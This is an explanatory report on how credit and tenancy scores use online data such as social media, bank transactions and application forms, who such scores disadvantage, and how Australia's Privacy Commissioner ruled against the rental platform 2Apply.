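# Credit and Tenancy Scores Built on Online Behaviour: How They Work, Whom They Disadvantage and How They Are Regulated

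## What credit and tenancy scores are and where online data enters them

A credit score is a number that lenders use to rank people by how likely they are to miss debt payments. A tenancy score is a number, grade or recommendation that ranks rental applicants by predicted risk to the landlord. Landlords often use credit scores as well. Most of these scores are based on records of past debts and court cases. Some also use online data, such as the phone people apply from, what they post, or the purchases in their bank records.

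Landlords get tenancy scores from screening companies, which sell reports or scores on rental applicants. Nobody seems to have a firm count of these companies. In *Digital Denials*, a report for the non-profit National Consumer Law Center, Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff (2023) put the US number at about 650 and the industry's revenue at between $1.3 billion and $3 billion a year. In *The Impact of Proptech and the Datafication of Real Estate*, Gilman uses sources from 2020 to put the number at more than 2,000 and says that nine in ten landlords buy their reports. The *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, draws on 17 companies in an industry of hundreds of small firms and a few large ones, and the agency says that the 17 may not be typical.

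### One rental application, from form to decision

The first step is easiest to see in Australia. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)*, the country's Privacy Commissioner, Kind (2026), described how rental applications pass through 2Apply. This application platform is a website through which applicants apply to a landlord's letting agent, and it has processed more than 8.5 million applications.

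The agent lists the flat and sends out a link. The applicant opens an account and fills in a profile: contact details, address history, job and income, referees, an emergency contact, whether they smoke, the names and ages of dependants, pets, and car registration number. The platform copies whichever of these details the form for that flat asks for. The agent has already chosen which questions appear, which are compulsory and which documents to request, and can give each document points and set a minimum total for each category. Applicants who cannot supply something may tick a box and explain why, but the form warns them that the gap may affect whether the agent considers them suitable. Once every co-applicant has submitted, the platform emails the agent, who reads the application and decides. The applicant can then see the application marked successful or unsuccessful.

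The points in this process only reflect the paperwork an applicant has provided. They are not a tenancy score, because they do not estimate whether the applicant will pay the rent. An adviser who sees a number on an application should ask whether it is a paperwork total or a tenancy score.

In the United States, the landlord or agent usually also orders a report from a screening company, and typically passes the cost on as an application fee. According to Wu and colleagues, the screening company obtains a credit report from one of the three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), which collect lenders' records of how people repay. The screening company adds criminal and housing court records, which it often buys from other firms or data brokers. Many companies also recommend that the landlord accept the applicant, reject them, or accept them on conditions such as a larger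 deposit. Sometimes the landlord sees only a score or the recommendation.

These parties overlap. TransUnion and Experian both run tenant screening businesses, and some listing sites sell screening too. Australian law does not let agents and landlords obtain consumer credit reports (Przhedetsky, 2024, *Mediating access*), though some ask applicants for them anyway. Equifax still has a role in Australian renting because it keeps a database of tenancies that renters breached or that ended early, and a large property website checks applicants against it.

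A person usually makes the final decision, but it is less clear how much that person adds. Przhedetsky cites research by Wonyoung So in which landlords tended to rely on the risk score even when they had more information. In Wu and colleagues' survey of attorneys, advocates and counsellors who help renters, 46% said that private landlords rarely or never looked at the information behind a report. Those respondents mostly meet renters who are already in difficulty, so the figure may overstate the problem. Both findings concern reports built on credit, eviction and criminal records, so it is an open question whether landlords would trust a score built on online data as readily.

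### What each score tries to predict

A landlord has to hand over a valuable property before knowing how the tenant will behave. In Australian research that Przhedetsky reviews, agents look for an "ability to pay" and an "ability to care" for the property. Industry associations and screening companies described similar concerns to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025) lists two risks that owners hope to reduce: tenants who do not meet the terms of the lease, and applicants who use false names or forged pay stubs. Owners of large, scattered portfolios have another reason to want a prediction of a tenant's behaviour, because they will probably never meet the applicant.

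A credit score estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan on time. Lenders have a simpler problem than landlords because they need to predict only this one outcome, which is easy to define and to check later against their own records.

Wu and colleagues found no evidence that credit scores predict whether people pay rent. Gilman notes that the usual credit scoring models count mortgage payments but not rent paid on time. Someone who has rented for twenty years and never paid late may therefore see little benefit in their credit score.

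Tenancy scores are supposed to fill that gap, but it is often unclear what they predict. A tenancy can go wrong through arrears, damage or trouble with neighbours, and a vendor that promises to measure an applicant's "reliability" has not said which of these it means to predict. Without a defined outcome, nobody can test the prediction. US regulation requires credit scores to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and federal regulators have reviewed the models that banks use. Wu and colleagues report that tenancy scores have no equivalent supervision, and conclude that there is no evidence these scores predict anything. Their organisation was suing a screening company at the time, and vendors may hold unpublished test results, but the burden of proof seems to lie with the vendors.

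### How a lender's process differs

Mortgage lenders run applications through an automated underwriting system, software that estimates the likelihood of repayment. GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025) reports that two such systems dominate the US market. They belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and they check whether a loan meets the companies' requirements. The lender still decides whether to approve the loan, but its decision depends heavily on whether it can sell the loan. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its reasons.

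Online behaviour has little visible part in mortgage lending. GAO found that lenders do not widely use AI to make credit decisions, and that the two big systems do not use it to decide which loans qualify, although machine learning helps produce some of their inputs, such as property valuations.

Online consumer lenders, by contrast, run the website as well as making the lending decision, so they can record how a person behaves on the site and put that straight into their models. Gilman reports that financial technology companies mine social media, search history and shopping history, and that some models factor in whether applicants type in capitals or how fast they scroll through the terms. Her sources are mostly law review articles from 2018 to 2020, which show that the practice exists but give little idea of how common it is.

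Lenders and landlords also need different things from a score. A lender can set a cut-off score, accept everyone above it, and refuse applicants below it or refer them for review. A landlord with one flat and thirty applicants has to turn away twenty-nine, including people who would have always paid the rent.

### Screening and sorting

Przhedetsky distinguishes two operations that vendors and researchers often treat as one. The first, screening, automatically searches for a particular attribute or tests whether an applicant meets a preset threshold. For example, a platform is screening when it checks whether the rent would exceed 30% of an applicant's stated income.

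Sorting means weighing many pieces of data to reach an overall evaluation. The result can be a number (scoring), a colour, letter or word (rating), or an ordered list (ranking). The Australian platform Snug scores applicants out of 100 for how well they match the landlord's preferences, and lets the agent rank them by score. SmartMove, a North American product, adds a rating to its score by colouring high scores green and low ones red. A list in order of arrival does not count as sorting in this sense, because no algorithm has evaluated anyone.

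The industry's terms do not reflect this distinction. Screening companies do both, and they often combine the two in a recommendation to reject by computing a score and then comparing it with a cut-off.

The difference between screening and sorting matters when an applicant contests a refusal. A screening rule depends on a fact or threshold that the applicant can ask about and perhaps disprove. When applicants are ranked, there may be no single fact to dispute. An applicant can pass every test and still lose to someone placed higher, and the landlord can always point to a better-qualified rival. Przhedetsky notes that applicants may be unable to tell whether they were screened or sorted.

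### Four kinds of online data

Device and session traces, which make up a person's digital footprint, are the least visible kind of online data. They include device type, email provider, time of day and scrolling speed. Much of this data reaches the lender without the applicant knowingly supplying it. The accounts of such traces come from lending. GAO's list of inputs for US tenant screening includes credit and criminal history, employment and income checks, and rental payment or eviction history, but no device data.

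Some vendors offer to screen applicants' social media. Certn, a North American company, advertises a search of posts, images and metadata for categories of "red flags" that include political speech. Przhedetsky, whose account relies on Certn's own marketing, could not establish what data the system was trained on or whether it distinguishes real warning signs from false ones.

The best independent evidence of online data being used in renting, at least in England, concerns bank and purchase records. Open Banking is a UK scheme that lets people share their bank transactions with other companies. Wallace, Burrows and colleagues, in *Understanding the role of open banking in digital tenant profiling*, find that tenant referencing platforms, the English counterpart of screening companies, use it to obtain detailed and often intimate banking data. The University of York (2024), announcing a policy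 paper by its own and Bristol researchers, reported that growing numbers of landlords and letting agents use Open Banking for affordability checks or are considering it. Sharing is formally optional, but Przhedetsky, citing work by Thomas Wainwright on UK rental platforms, says renters increasingly have to agree to it if they want a landlord to consider them.

Application platforms collect a fourth kind of data, applicants' answers and the way they give them, as in the 2Apply profile. Snug has asked applicants whether they receive government benefits, and another Australian company, 10ant Profiles, turns the answers to 15 questions into a "Safety Score" from 0 to 100. This kind of data overlaps with session traces, since typing in capitals, for example, is both a feature of an answer and a piece of behaviour.

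The older records refer to events that somebody can look up. A credit file lists a person's loans and repayments as lenders report them, and FICO, the dominant US credit score, weighs payment history, outstanding debt, debt relative to available credit, length of credit history and applications for new credit. An eviction record shows that a landlord went to court, and it can appear in a report even if the tenant won. A criminal record may concern an arrest that never led to a conviction. These records are often wrong or misleading, and CDT (2023), a US digital rights group, objects that they hold people to their past after their circumstances have changed. But an applicant can show that a debt or court case belongs to another person.

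The model of an applicant's phone is not a record of payments. It is a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, in this case perhaps income. A lender can record the phone model correctly and still learn little about the applicant, and a right to correct errors does not help when there is no error. Bank records are more like the credit file, since they show actual payments, often including rent.

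It is hard to say how far tenancy scores draw on online data. A product described as "AI" may use only traditional records. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* describes AI tools that run criminal checks, assess eviction history and pull credit scores. US accounts of tenant screening don't mention online data, but screening companies disclose so little about their inputs that this is only weak evidence that no one uses it.

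### Thin files and protected groups

The main argument for using new data is that it could help thin-file applicants, people with too little credit history to receive a credit score. If other data can show that such a person pays reliably, a lender can approve someone it would otherwise have turned away. A 2015 CFPB report, cited by Gilman, estimated that 11% of US adults had no credit history and a further 8.3% had too little to score. These figures are old, but they explain why lenders took an interest.

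Alternative data means any data used for scoring that is not in a traditional credit file, including both rent payment records and scrolling speed. Freddie Mac told GAO that adding alternative credit variables to its system in 2023 helped raise acceptance rates, particularly for Black borrowers. That is the company's own account, and it does not show that device traces or social media data would have the same effect.

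A protected group is people who share a characteristic, such as race or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Protected characteristics vary by country and statute. The US Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and family status. In Australia, as Przhedetsky notes, receiving welfare benefits is not a protected characteristic, so an applicant whom an algorithm scores lower for receiving them would probably have no claim under discrimination law.

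Discrimination by intent means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Discrimination by effect, which US law calls disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group. It is unlawful in some fields if the rule lacks a justification. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate by effect because, as Gilman points out, a postcode, surname or college can serve as a proxy for race.

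## Finding out which online data a scoring product uses

Checking a score for proxies requires knowing what goes into it, but vendors rarely publish a full list. Outsiders usually have to piece the inputs together from advertisements, legal documents and whatever the company discloses on request. A company may also collect data that it never uses in its score, and even a complete list of inputs would not show how much each one counts.

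### How much each kind of source proves

Marketing is the easiest source to find but the weakest, because vendors gain from exaggerating what their products can detect. Help pages for existing customers are usually better, because customers would notice if the instructions were wrong, but even these can disagree. Snug, the Australian application platform, lists market conditions among the inputs to its match score on one help page, but adds on another, written for renters, that it does not currently use them.

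A privacy notice sets a limit on what a company may collect. *RentTech platforms have your data, whether you like it or not*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, examines the policies of seven rental platforms, including Snug and 2Apply, and concludes that they give the companies access to excessive personal information. But companies tend to write these notices broadly, so a notice may mention social media data that the company has never collected. An omission is more informative, at least where the law requires full disclosure, because a company that collected the omitted data would be breaking the law.

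Patents are often more specific. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Lenddo, a company that scored borrowers, listed biometric data and data about applicants' friends and the places they visit in its patent. Companies patent many things they never build, so a patent doesn't prove that a product uses the data it lists. The evidence against Lenddo is stronger because the company also asked applicants for their Facebook usernames and passwords.

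Applicants can ask for their own data. The Markup explains that in the United States, a landlord who refuses someone because of a screening report must name the company that produced it but does not have to provide the report, so the applicant has to request it from the company. The reply is good evidence of what the company held about that person, but it seldom explains how the score was calculated. In the University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026), the researcher Sophia Maalsen says companies rarely disclose their criteria or how they calculate scores. Asking the landlord may not help either, since GAO warns that owners can struggle to explain an algorithm's decision. An adviser should request any ratings or inferences as well as the raw data, because a company may delete an applicant's posts after scoring them and keep only the result.

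Lawsuits can reveal more. In discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents, an expert for the applicant may get to examine the model itself, although courts often keep such material confidential. The complaint that opens a case is weaker evidence because nobody has tested its claims yet. For instance, techyes (2024) reported that renters who sued the screening company SafeRent described a score that used credit history and debts unrelated to rent, which are older types of records rather than online behaviour.

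A regulator can get answers from companies that would ignore a researcher. For *Always, sometimes, or never?* (2018), British Columbia's acting Information and Privacy Commissioner, Drew McArthur, asked eight for-profit and five non-profit landlords for their application forms and an explanation of how they used, stored and shared the answers. He could then compare what landlords told him with what they did. One landlord told him its questions were optional but warned on its form that it might refuse incomplete applications. Another collected far more information than it had disclosed in its privacy policy.

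McArthur's published list of every type of information requested on the 13 forms includes bank statements, tax assessments and credit card details, but no social media accounts. Twelve of the forms also included a request for consent to the landlord collecting information from any source, which would presumably cover a search of the applicant's posts. It is unclear from the forms alone whether these landlords looked applicants up online.

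Investigators can also test a product on a volunteer and examine the output. Much of the public evidence about Tenant Assured, the best-known attempt to score renters from social media, comes from a reporter who did this.

### Tenant Assured, from login to report

Score Assured, a British start-up, launched its first product, Tenant Assured, in the UK in 2016. The company's co-founder, Steve Thornhill, ran a report on Caitlin Dewey of the *Washington Post*, who described it in an article that also appeared in the Daily Herald as *Startup will help landlords, employers mine intimate data from your Facebook page*.

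A landlord sent the applicant a link, and the applicant then gave the software access to between one and four accounts on Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and Instagram. The company said, in wording quoted by TriplePundit (2016), that the software could then search "millions of data points, both public and private".

Accounts conflict on how private this data was. Dewey wrote that the software scraped entire conversation threads and private messages. Thornhill denied this to Hackett (2016) in *This Invasive App Wants to Sell Your Private Data to Landlords*, saying the company looked at what people posted but not at their Facebook Messenger chats or direct messages. A day later, The Verge's *Startup lets landlords scan tenants' Facebook*, which also drew on an interview with Thornhill, again described a scan of private conversations. The company's own wording is consistent with both accounts, since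 a post on a locked profile is also private. The list of permissions the software requested from each network might show which account is right, but none of these reporters published it.

The software then searched the text for particular words. Dewey's report listed every tweet in which she had used "loan" or "pregnant". Common Dreams (2016) gave a longer list that included "wasted", "broke" and "weed", and Thornhill told Hackett that the company also looked for "terrorist" and "murder" and checked how often someone went on holiday. Counting words doesn't show why someone used them, so a joke could look like a confession, and a journalist who writes about student loans could look much like someone who can't repay one.

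The landlord received a report on the applicant. Dewey's report named her closest friends and her interests, and broke her personality down into percentages. Reports also gave a "financial stress level", which according to The Verge depended on how often phrases such as "no money", "poor" and "staying in" appeared in a person's posts. Another percentage showed how confident the company was that the applicant would pay the rent. Frequent use of social media logins for shopping and leisure lowered that percentage. None of the press accounts includes a test of it against actual rent payments.

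Reports could also reveal an applicant's age or pregnancy and flag someone as "new to country". Dewey pointed out that US housing law prohibits discrimination on some of these grounds, and that applicants could not view or dispute their ratings.

Thornhill's main defence was that applicants consented. He said the software read nothing until they agreed, and that it produced a single report with no monitoring afterwards. He accepted that keyword counts could be crude, but said landlords were supposed to combine them with their own judgement and were responsible for obeying discrimination law. The company had no plans to enter the US market. He believed the product complied with UK discrimination law and said he would double-check.

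His better argument, which he made to The Verge, was the familiar one that social media might help young people who have no credit score. That would be a benefit if the score could predict rent payments, but nobody had shown that it could. Consent also means less in a city with few vacant flats, because an applicant who declines may lose the flat.

After the initial criticism, the company told The Verge that it might reconsider how the software worked. Public information about the product seems to end there, so it is unclear whether the company withdrew it, sold it or ran out of customers. No figures have emerged on how many landlords bought a report.

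### Products that rate conduct and character

Certn, the North American company whose "red flags" Przhedetsky described, sells a narrower search than Tenant Assured did. Certn says in its help page *Social Media checks* that it analyses public content by or about a candidate on social media, in the news and elsewhere on the web. The candidate supplies their usernames and must consent. Software then looks for "risk indicators" such as hate speech, bullying, drugs and obscene language in posts and images, including text inside images, such as meme captions. Certn adds in *Social Media Background Checks* that it can search for custom keywords, so two clients could buy the same check and have it look for different things.

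Certn's clients may order the check for "employment or tenancy purposes" if the candidate lives in Australia, the United States or Canada outside Québec. But the reasons Certn gives for ordering one all concern employees, such as the cost of a bad hire or damage to a brand, so renting doesn't look like the main market. Certn describes a search for flagged content, not a prediction of rent payments, so in Przhedetsky's terms the check is closer to screening than to scoring.

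Douglas Magazine's *When Finding the Perfect Renter Goes Beyond the Credit Check* describes an earlier Certn tool, Claire, which the company developed in 2017 with a behavioural psychologist to evaluate renters on personality as well as credit. Two property firms, Pemberton Holmes and Devon Properties, signed up for a pilot.

Snug's match score is far more conventional. Snug says it depends on the property, the completeness of the renter's profile, and how well the application fits the owner's preferences for rent, start date and length of lease. Snug also says the score does not use protected characteristics or "social proxy data", which it does not define. None of the named inputs measures how an applicant behaves online, and the score measures fit with a property, not the risk of missed rent. The broad category "rental application data" leaves some doubt about what the score uses, since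 it could include answers to Snug's question about government benefits.

Snug applicants can see their match score change as they edit their profile, which makes the score unusually easy for an outsider to test. Snug says that offering more rent brings no advantage. A volunteer could change only the rent offer, or only the answer about benefits, and see whether the score changes. This could prove one of the company's statements wrong, though it would not reveal the whole formula.

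Przhedetsky also describes two products that rate character directly. Pendo, a Canadian company, gave applicants an overall score out of 100 and rated them low, average or high on qualities such as honesty, credibility and stability. It claimed to gauge "ethics, honesty, intelligence, attitudes, and beliefs". The input to the other product, from 10ant Profiles, is known because applicants typed in their answers to a 15-question test. The test produced percentages and colour ratings for how an applicant would care for a property, and the company called its metrics scientifically valid. Przhedetsky notes that Pendo and similar companies have offered no evidence that such assessments rest on causal inference.

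Certn and Snug still have help pages for these products in 2026, although Certn's page calls X by its old name, Twitter, and may not be recent. Pendo and 10ant Profiles no longer seem to have current product pages, but this is only weak evidence that they have closed, since small property companies often change names or owners. Naborly, for example, published a sample report with predictions of late payment, property damage and eviction until another screening company, SingleKey, bought it in 2022.

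That example comes from *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), one of the few US accounts to describe online data in tenant screening. TechEquity, the Californian advocacy group that published it, also found two newer offers. Rent Butter combines bank transactions with credit behaviour and estimates an applicant's financial "runway". Tract, a data research firm, claims in its marketing that AI can study "public social records" for signs of undisclosed pets or smoking. Tract doesn't advertise tenant screening directly on its website, and TechEquity relied on its LinkedIn posts. A third company, Wave Screenings, describes in *Social Media Check* a service for landlords and employers that searches for negative text and images, which trained human analysts then review.

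A score that sounds modern may still use only traditional records. TechEquity suggests that ResidentScore, the tenancy score from the credit bureau TransUnion, combines applicants' details with outside data on the market or other tenants. TransUnion says in *Good tenant qualities* that it built the score from the rental outcomes of more than 1.5 million people and uses nearly 1,000 credit variables. It also claims that the score predicts evictions 15% better than a general credit score. If this marketing material is accurate, most or all of the inputs come from credit files.

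### Bank accounts in UK referencing

Thomas Wainwright's 2023 study of UK rental platforms, as Przhedetsky summarises it, found that some companies use the bank data they get through Open Banking only to check whether an applicant can afford the rent, while others use it to rank applicants against one another.

Wainwright also found that smaller companies tend to follow their own ideas about how to use the data, so their algorithms vary more. Two firms could connect to the same account and reach different conclusions if one looked only for a salary and the other also counted overdrafts or spending. An adviser who knows that a referencing company had access to a client's account therefore still needs to ask which transactions the company extracted, how many months they covered, and whether it used anything beyond income and rent.

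### Credit scores from shopping and friends

Some lenders and credit scoring companies went further than landlords. Lenddo was one of the first to use social networks, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* quotes critics who accused it of refusing applicants whose Facebook friends had repaid a Lenddo loan late. The patent supports the claim that Lenddo wanted to know who an applicant's friends were, but it does not prove that a single late-paying friend led to a refusal.

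In China, Sesame Credit, run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, used data from a platform where people shopped. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) lists it with Tencent and Lenddo among the companies whose credit scores drew on online shopping and social media activity. The paper also cites a worry that, while people can improve a traditional credit score by borrowing less, these newer scores may reward them for buying and renting through the platform and for having highly rated friends.

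People with high Sesame Credit scores have reportedly been able to rent some homes without a deposit. This would directly link online behaviour to housing, though in a different way from Tenant Assured. High scorers would save money upfront, while people with lower scores could still rent if they could afford the deposit. There is no solid evidence on how many landlords took part.

### How many landlords use online data

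TechEquity's finding that 20% of landlords receive "predictive information" is the figure most likely to come up in arguments about predictive scoring. The group worked with Wonyoung So, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, and a market research firm to survey about 400 landlords and more than 1,000 renters in California. The researchers asked landlords to tick every type of information they received from their tenant screening service, and 20.67% ticked "Predictive Information", fewer than ticked any other type.

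TechEquity describes predictive analysis as combining an applicant's own records with sources such as market data, other renters' outcomes and social media profiles. But the survey option that landlords ticked mentioned none of these, so a landlord who received ResidentScore could reasonably have ticked it even if every input came from a credit file. TechEquity says it is unclear what data these scores use. The survey is useful evidence that landlords believe they are buying predictions, but it can't show how many of them use online behaviour.

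Surveys of renters are even weaker evidence, because renters often cannot know whether a tenant score was used. In CHOICE's *Your data, open for inspection*, 21% of Australian renters aged 18 to 34 reported that someone had used one to assess their application. When TechEquity asked its respondents which company had screened them, only 3% named a screening company, and 76% named their landlord or property manager. Renters might also count a match score like Snug's as a tenant score.

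Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a US group that studies technology and inequality, responded to the coverage of Tenant Assured with *Don't let the hype over "social media scores" distract you*. He called such scores "pretty much a myth", arguing that US law made them risky for social networks and landlords and that nobody knew whether they predicted anything. He thought the publicity drew attention away from larger problems, such as abusive debt collection and the millions of people without a usable credit record.

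Rieke also pointed to the platforms' own rules. Earlier in 2016, Facebook had told outside developers not to use its data for decisions about eligibility, including whether to approve an application or how much interest to charge. LinkedIn and the jobs site Monster had adopted similar policies. These policies seem to prohibit much of what Tenant Assured was selling, yet the company was promoting the product that June, so a platform's ban is poor evidence that its data isn't being used this way.

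Enforcement is also likely to be uneven. Meta, which owns Facebook, now reviews whether apps use their permissions as their developers originally claimed, and asks developers for login details so that its reviewers can examine the software. This could catch a product that connects to applicants' accounts, but is less likely to catch a company that reads public posts or a landlord who searches for an applicant's name online.

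Rieke was writing about the United States in 2016, and he acknowledged that companies elsewhere were beginning to make important decisions based on people's online behaviour. Several companies have since offered landlords social media checks, so "myth" is now too strong a word for the products, though it may still be about right for their use. *Implications of tenant data collection in housing* (Maalsen, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) found that Australian private renters commonly have to supply identity documents, payslips, bank statements and references, and that agents check tenancy databases. Its list does not include social media. It also found that scores are mostly used to rate applicants and the completeness of their applications.

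Rieke's point about priorities has held up better. Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* concentrates on the eviction, criminal and credit records that make up the usual US report. It also objects to screening companies telling landlords whether an applicant is eligible, because this can "overshadow" the underlying data. An adviser whose client has been refused in the United States should probably check the ordinary records first and look for online data only if those records don't explain the refusal.

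### Grading the evidence

In the table below, "documented" means someone other than the seller has reported or observed the use, "advertised" means a company offers it, and "alleged" means the claim is disputed or lacks solid confirmation.

| Kind of online data | Grade | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | Documented in renting | Wallace and colleagues and Wainwright studied UK platforms; how each firm uses the data varies |
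| Answers and completeness of an online application | Documented in renting | Maalsen and colleagues describe the practice in Australia; Snug publishes its inputs in outline |
| Device and session traces | Documented in lending | Gilman reports the practice but not how common it is; none of the tenancy products above advertises it |
| Online shopping and social networks | Documented in credit scoring | *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* names three companies; deposit-free home rental through Sesame Credit is only alleged here |
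| Personality tests | Advertised | 10ant Profiles sold one to the rental market; two property firms signed up to pilot Certn's Claire |
| Public social media posts | Advertised | Certn, Wave Screenings and Tract offer searches; the number of landlords who buy them is unknown |
| Social media content behind a login | Documented in one product | Dewey obtained a Tenant Assured report in 2016; no later use has come to light |
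| Private messages | Alleged | Dewey and The Verge reported that Tenant Assured read them; Thornhill denied it |

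## Deciding which personal data an applicant may be asked for

Once an adviser knows which data a score uses, they can check whether the company had a right to collect it. Under privacy law in Australia and Europe, a company must need each item for its purpose and must obtain it fairly. It may break the first rule by asking for something it has no use for, even if it asks openly, or the second by pressuring people into supplying something it does need.

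In renting, the fullest answer to both questions comes from Australia. In April 2026 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that the application platform 2Apply had asked for too much personal data and had done so unfairly. The case concerned an online form, not a tenancy score, but both questions also apply to scoring because a company has to collect data before it can use it in a score.

### Why consent is weak

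Applicants' agreement to share unusual data means little if they think they will lose a home by refusing, though companies that collect such data often cite that agreement in their defence, as Tenant Assured's co-founder did. "Renters often lack real choice when making rental applications," Kind said when the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) announced her decision.

Applicants cannot choose a less intrusive platform, because the letting agent chooses it. Kind noted that agents had sometimes refused to accept applications made any other way. Queensland requires agents to offer at least two ways to apply, but other states had not done the same when she ruled.

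Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely. According to its preamble, consent is not free when someone has no genuine choice or would suffer for refusing. This seems to describe applicants who expect to lose the flat if they refuse. Australian law reaches a similar result by requiring companies to have a reasonable need for any ordinary personal information they collect, even if the applicant agrees to provide it.

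In a 2023 CHOICE survey of 1,000 Australian renters, reported in *Rent platform 2Apply ordered to stop demanding excessive personal info from renters*, 41% had felt pressured by an agent or landlord to use a rental platform. Six in ten were uncomfortable with the amount and type of information the platform collected, and 29% had decided against applying through a platform because of that discomfort. The last figure shows that some renters can refuse, but it doesn't measure what they lost by refusing.

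Kind also cites a survey published by the Tenants' Union of New South Wales in March 2023, in which 91.7% of respondents were uncomfortable. A tenants' organisation probably hears more from people with complaints, so CHOICE's figure is safer to quote. Both surveys are more than three years old, and several states have changed their rules since.

### How Kind tested the questions on the form

Kind opened the investigation in March 2025 on her own initiative. It covered the five years since the general release of 2Apply, which belongs to the company IRE.

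Agents who use the default questions that IRE offers ask applicants for two years of address and employment history and enough identity documents to reach 60 points. A passport, birth certificate or marriage certificate counts for 40 points, and a payslip, bank statement or child support statement counts for 20.

IRE argued that it was only an intermediary for the agents, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Dark patterns in focus* (2026). Kind disagreed because IRE had developed and maintained the list, which meant it was collecting the data in its own right and had its own duties under the Privacy Act.

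To test necessity, she first identified what the company does and then asked whether it reasonably needed each item to do it. An item is "reasonably necessary" only if a reasonable, well-informed person would agree that the company needs it. The company does not have to show that the item is indispensable, but it is not enough for the item to be "merely helpful, desirable, or convenient".

The first step matters because a company that describes its work broadly enough can justify almost any question. IRE said that its functions included providing a service to applicants and agents. Kind thought this too general and settled on a narrower purpose, helping to process complete tenancy applications. IRE also said that it needed the data to improve its forms. Kind called this circular, because if agents ask for more questions and IRE adds them, the improvement is the same data collection that it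 is supposed to justify.

For the second step, Kind looked at state tenancy laws, official guidance and discrimination law to work out what an agent needs to know. She concluded that an item had to help establish who the applicant is, whether they can pay the rent, or whether they are likely to look after the property. She ordered IRE to stop collecting ten items that failed this test.

| Item | IRE's reason for asking | Kind's answer |
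|---|---|---|
| Gender | Housemates may have a preference | The listing can state the preference |
| Names and ages of dependants | Helps agents judge whether the home is suitable and whether the applicant will look after it | Establishes neither ability to pay nor likely care, and may lead to discrimination |
| Student status | Relevant to ability to pay | Does not establish ability to pay |
| Bankruptcy status | Indicates whether the applicant can pay for the whole lease | Evidence of income or other resources is enough |
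| Retirement status | Retired people may object to choosing between "employed" and "unemployed" | Evidence of income or other resources is enough |
| Living history over two years | Helps agents check references | Referees' names and contact details are enough |
| Ownership of a home or investment property | Lets agents offer other services | Establishes neither ability to pay nor likely care |
| Applications for other properties | None recorded | Establishes neither ability to pay nor likely care |
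| Applications for bond or rent assistance | Lets agents offer support | Risks profiling of people on social security |
| Citizenship and visa expiry | Shows whether the applicant can keep to the whole lease | Establishes neither ability to pay nor likely care |

Kind found that IRE could manage with less information in five other areas: emergency contacts, vehicles, identity documents, proof of income and employment details. Timing was a large part of the problem. An agent may need a tenant's emergency contact or car registration, but 2Apply collected them from every applicant, including those who would never move in. Identity documents were also requested too early. At first an agent only needs to tell applicants apart, and can inspect a passport or use a secure verification service before offering the lease.

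IRE also agreed to stop asking about smoking and past bond claims, so Kind made no decision on those two questions.

Kind's answer on investment property is convincing, since it is hard to see why an agent would need to know about it. Her answer on visas is less so. She dismissed the question in a sentence, but a visa that expires halfway through a lease does seem relevant to whether the tenant can stay and pay. Her answer on living history may only change how agents get the data, since an agent who phones a former landlord will probably learn where the applicant lived and why they left.

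Her comparison with banks is also weaker than it looks. She wrote that two years of income history was far more than lenders ask for. Two large Australian banks ask for only the two latest payslips for a personal loan, but according to her own footnote, a third, NAB, asks for employment details covering three years.

### Unfair pressure in the design of the form

Australia's Privacy Act also requires companies to collect data by fair means, but does not define "fair". The regulator's guidelines list intimidation, deception and unreasonable intrusion as unfair, which Kind treated as examples rather than a complete list. She weighed six circumstances: the power of agents and landlords over renters, the housing shortage, the lack of choice between platforms, the excessive questions, the risk of data breaches, and the design of the form.

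It was the first time that Kind had considered design under this rule. She used the term "online choice architecture" for the way that a website presents choices and so influences them, and criticised three features of 2Apply's form:

- Kind called the form's warning about incomplete applications confirmshaming, which means making people feel guilty or embarrassed about a choice that does not suit the company.
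- Agents could add a note saying that the requested information would "help speed up your application process". This was biased framing, because it mentioned a benefit of sharing data and none of the risks.
- Applicants had to accept direct marketing in order to apply. They could unsubscribe later but could not opt out on the form. Kind called this bundled consent, since one agreement covered two unrelated purposes.

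Kind accepted that the first two statements were not necessarily untrue. Agents do seem to favour complete applications. That makes the warning a difficult example, because deleting it would leave applicants unaware that a gap could hurt their chances. The marketing condition is a much clearer case, because nobody needs to receive advertising to rent a flat.

The commercial law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Data minimisation and dark patterns*, called the language in the two statements very mild. It also pointed out that IRE had no control over the housing shortage or the balance of power in the market, and that Kind had counted the excessive questions twice, once under each rule. The objection about double counting has some force, because if asking for too much is itself unfair, a company that fails the necessity test is already close to failing the fairness test. The objection about market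 conditions seems weaker, because although IRE did not cause the shortage, it designed its form for people who were living through it.

### The orders and the appeal

Kind gave IRE 60 days to stop collecting the ten items. She also ordered it to pay for an independent reviewer to examine the five items it could reduce, the design of the form, and how long IRE keeps data. The reviewer's report was due within six months. IRE then has until April 2027 to tell the regulator what it has changed and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

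Kind formally found that IRE had breached two privacy principles, but she imposed no fine and awarded no compensation. CHOICE understated this result when it wrote that the company only had to agree to stop, without admitting fault. Kind praised IRE for cooperating during the investigation and agreeing to drop several questions, though it did not admit that it had broken the law.

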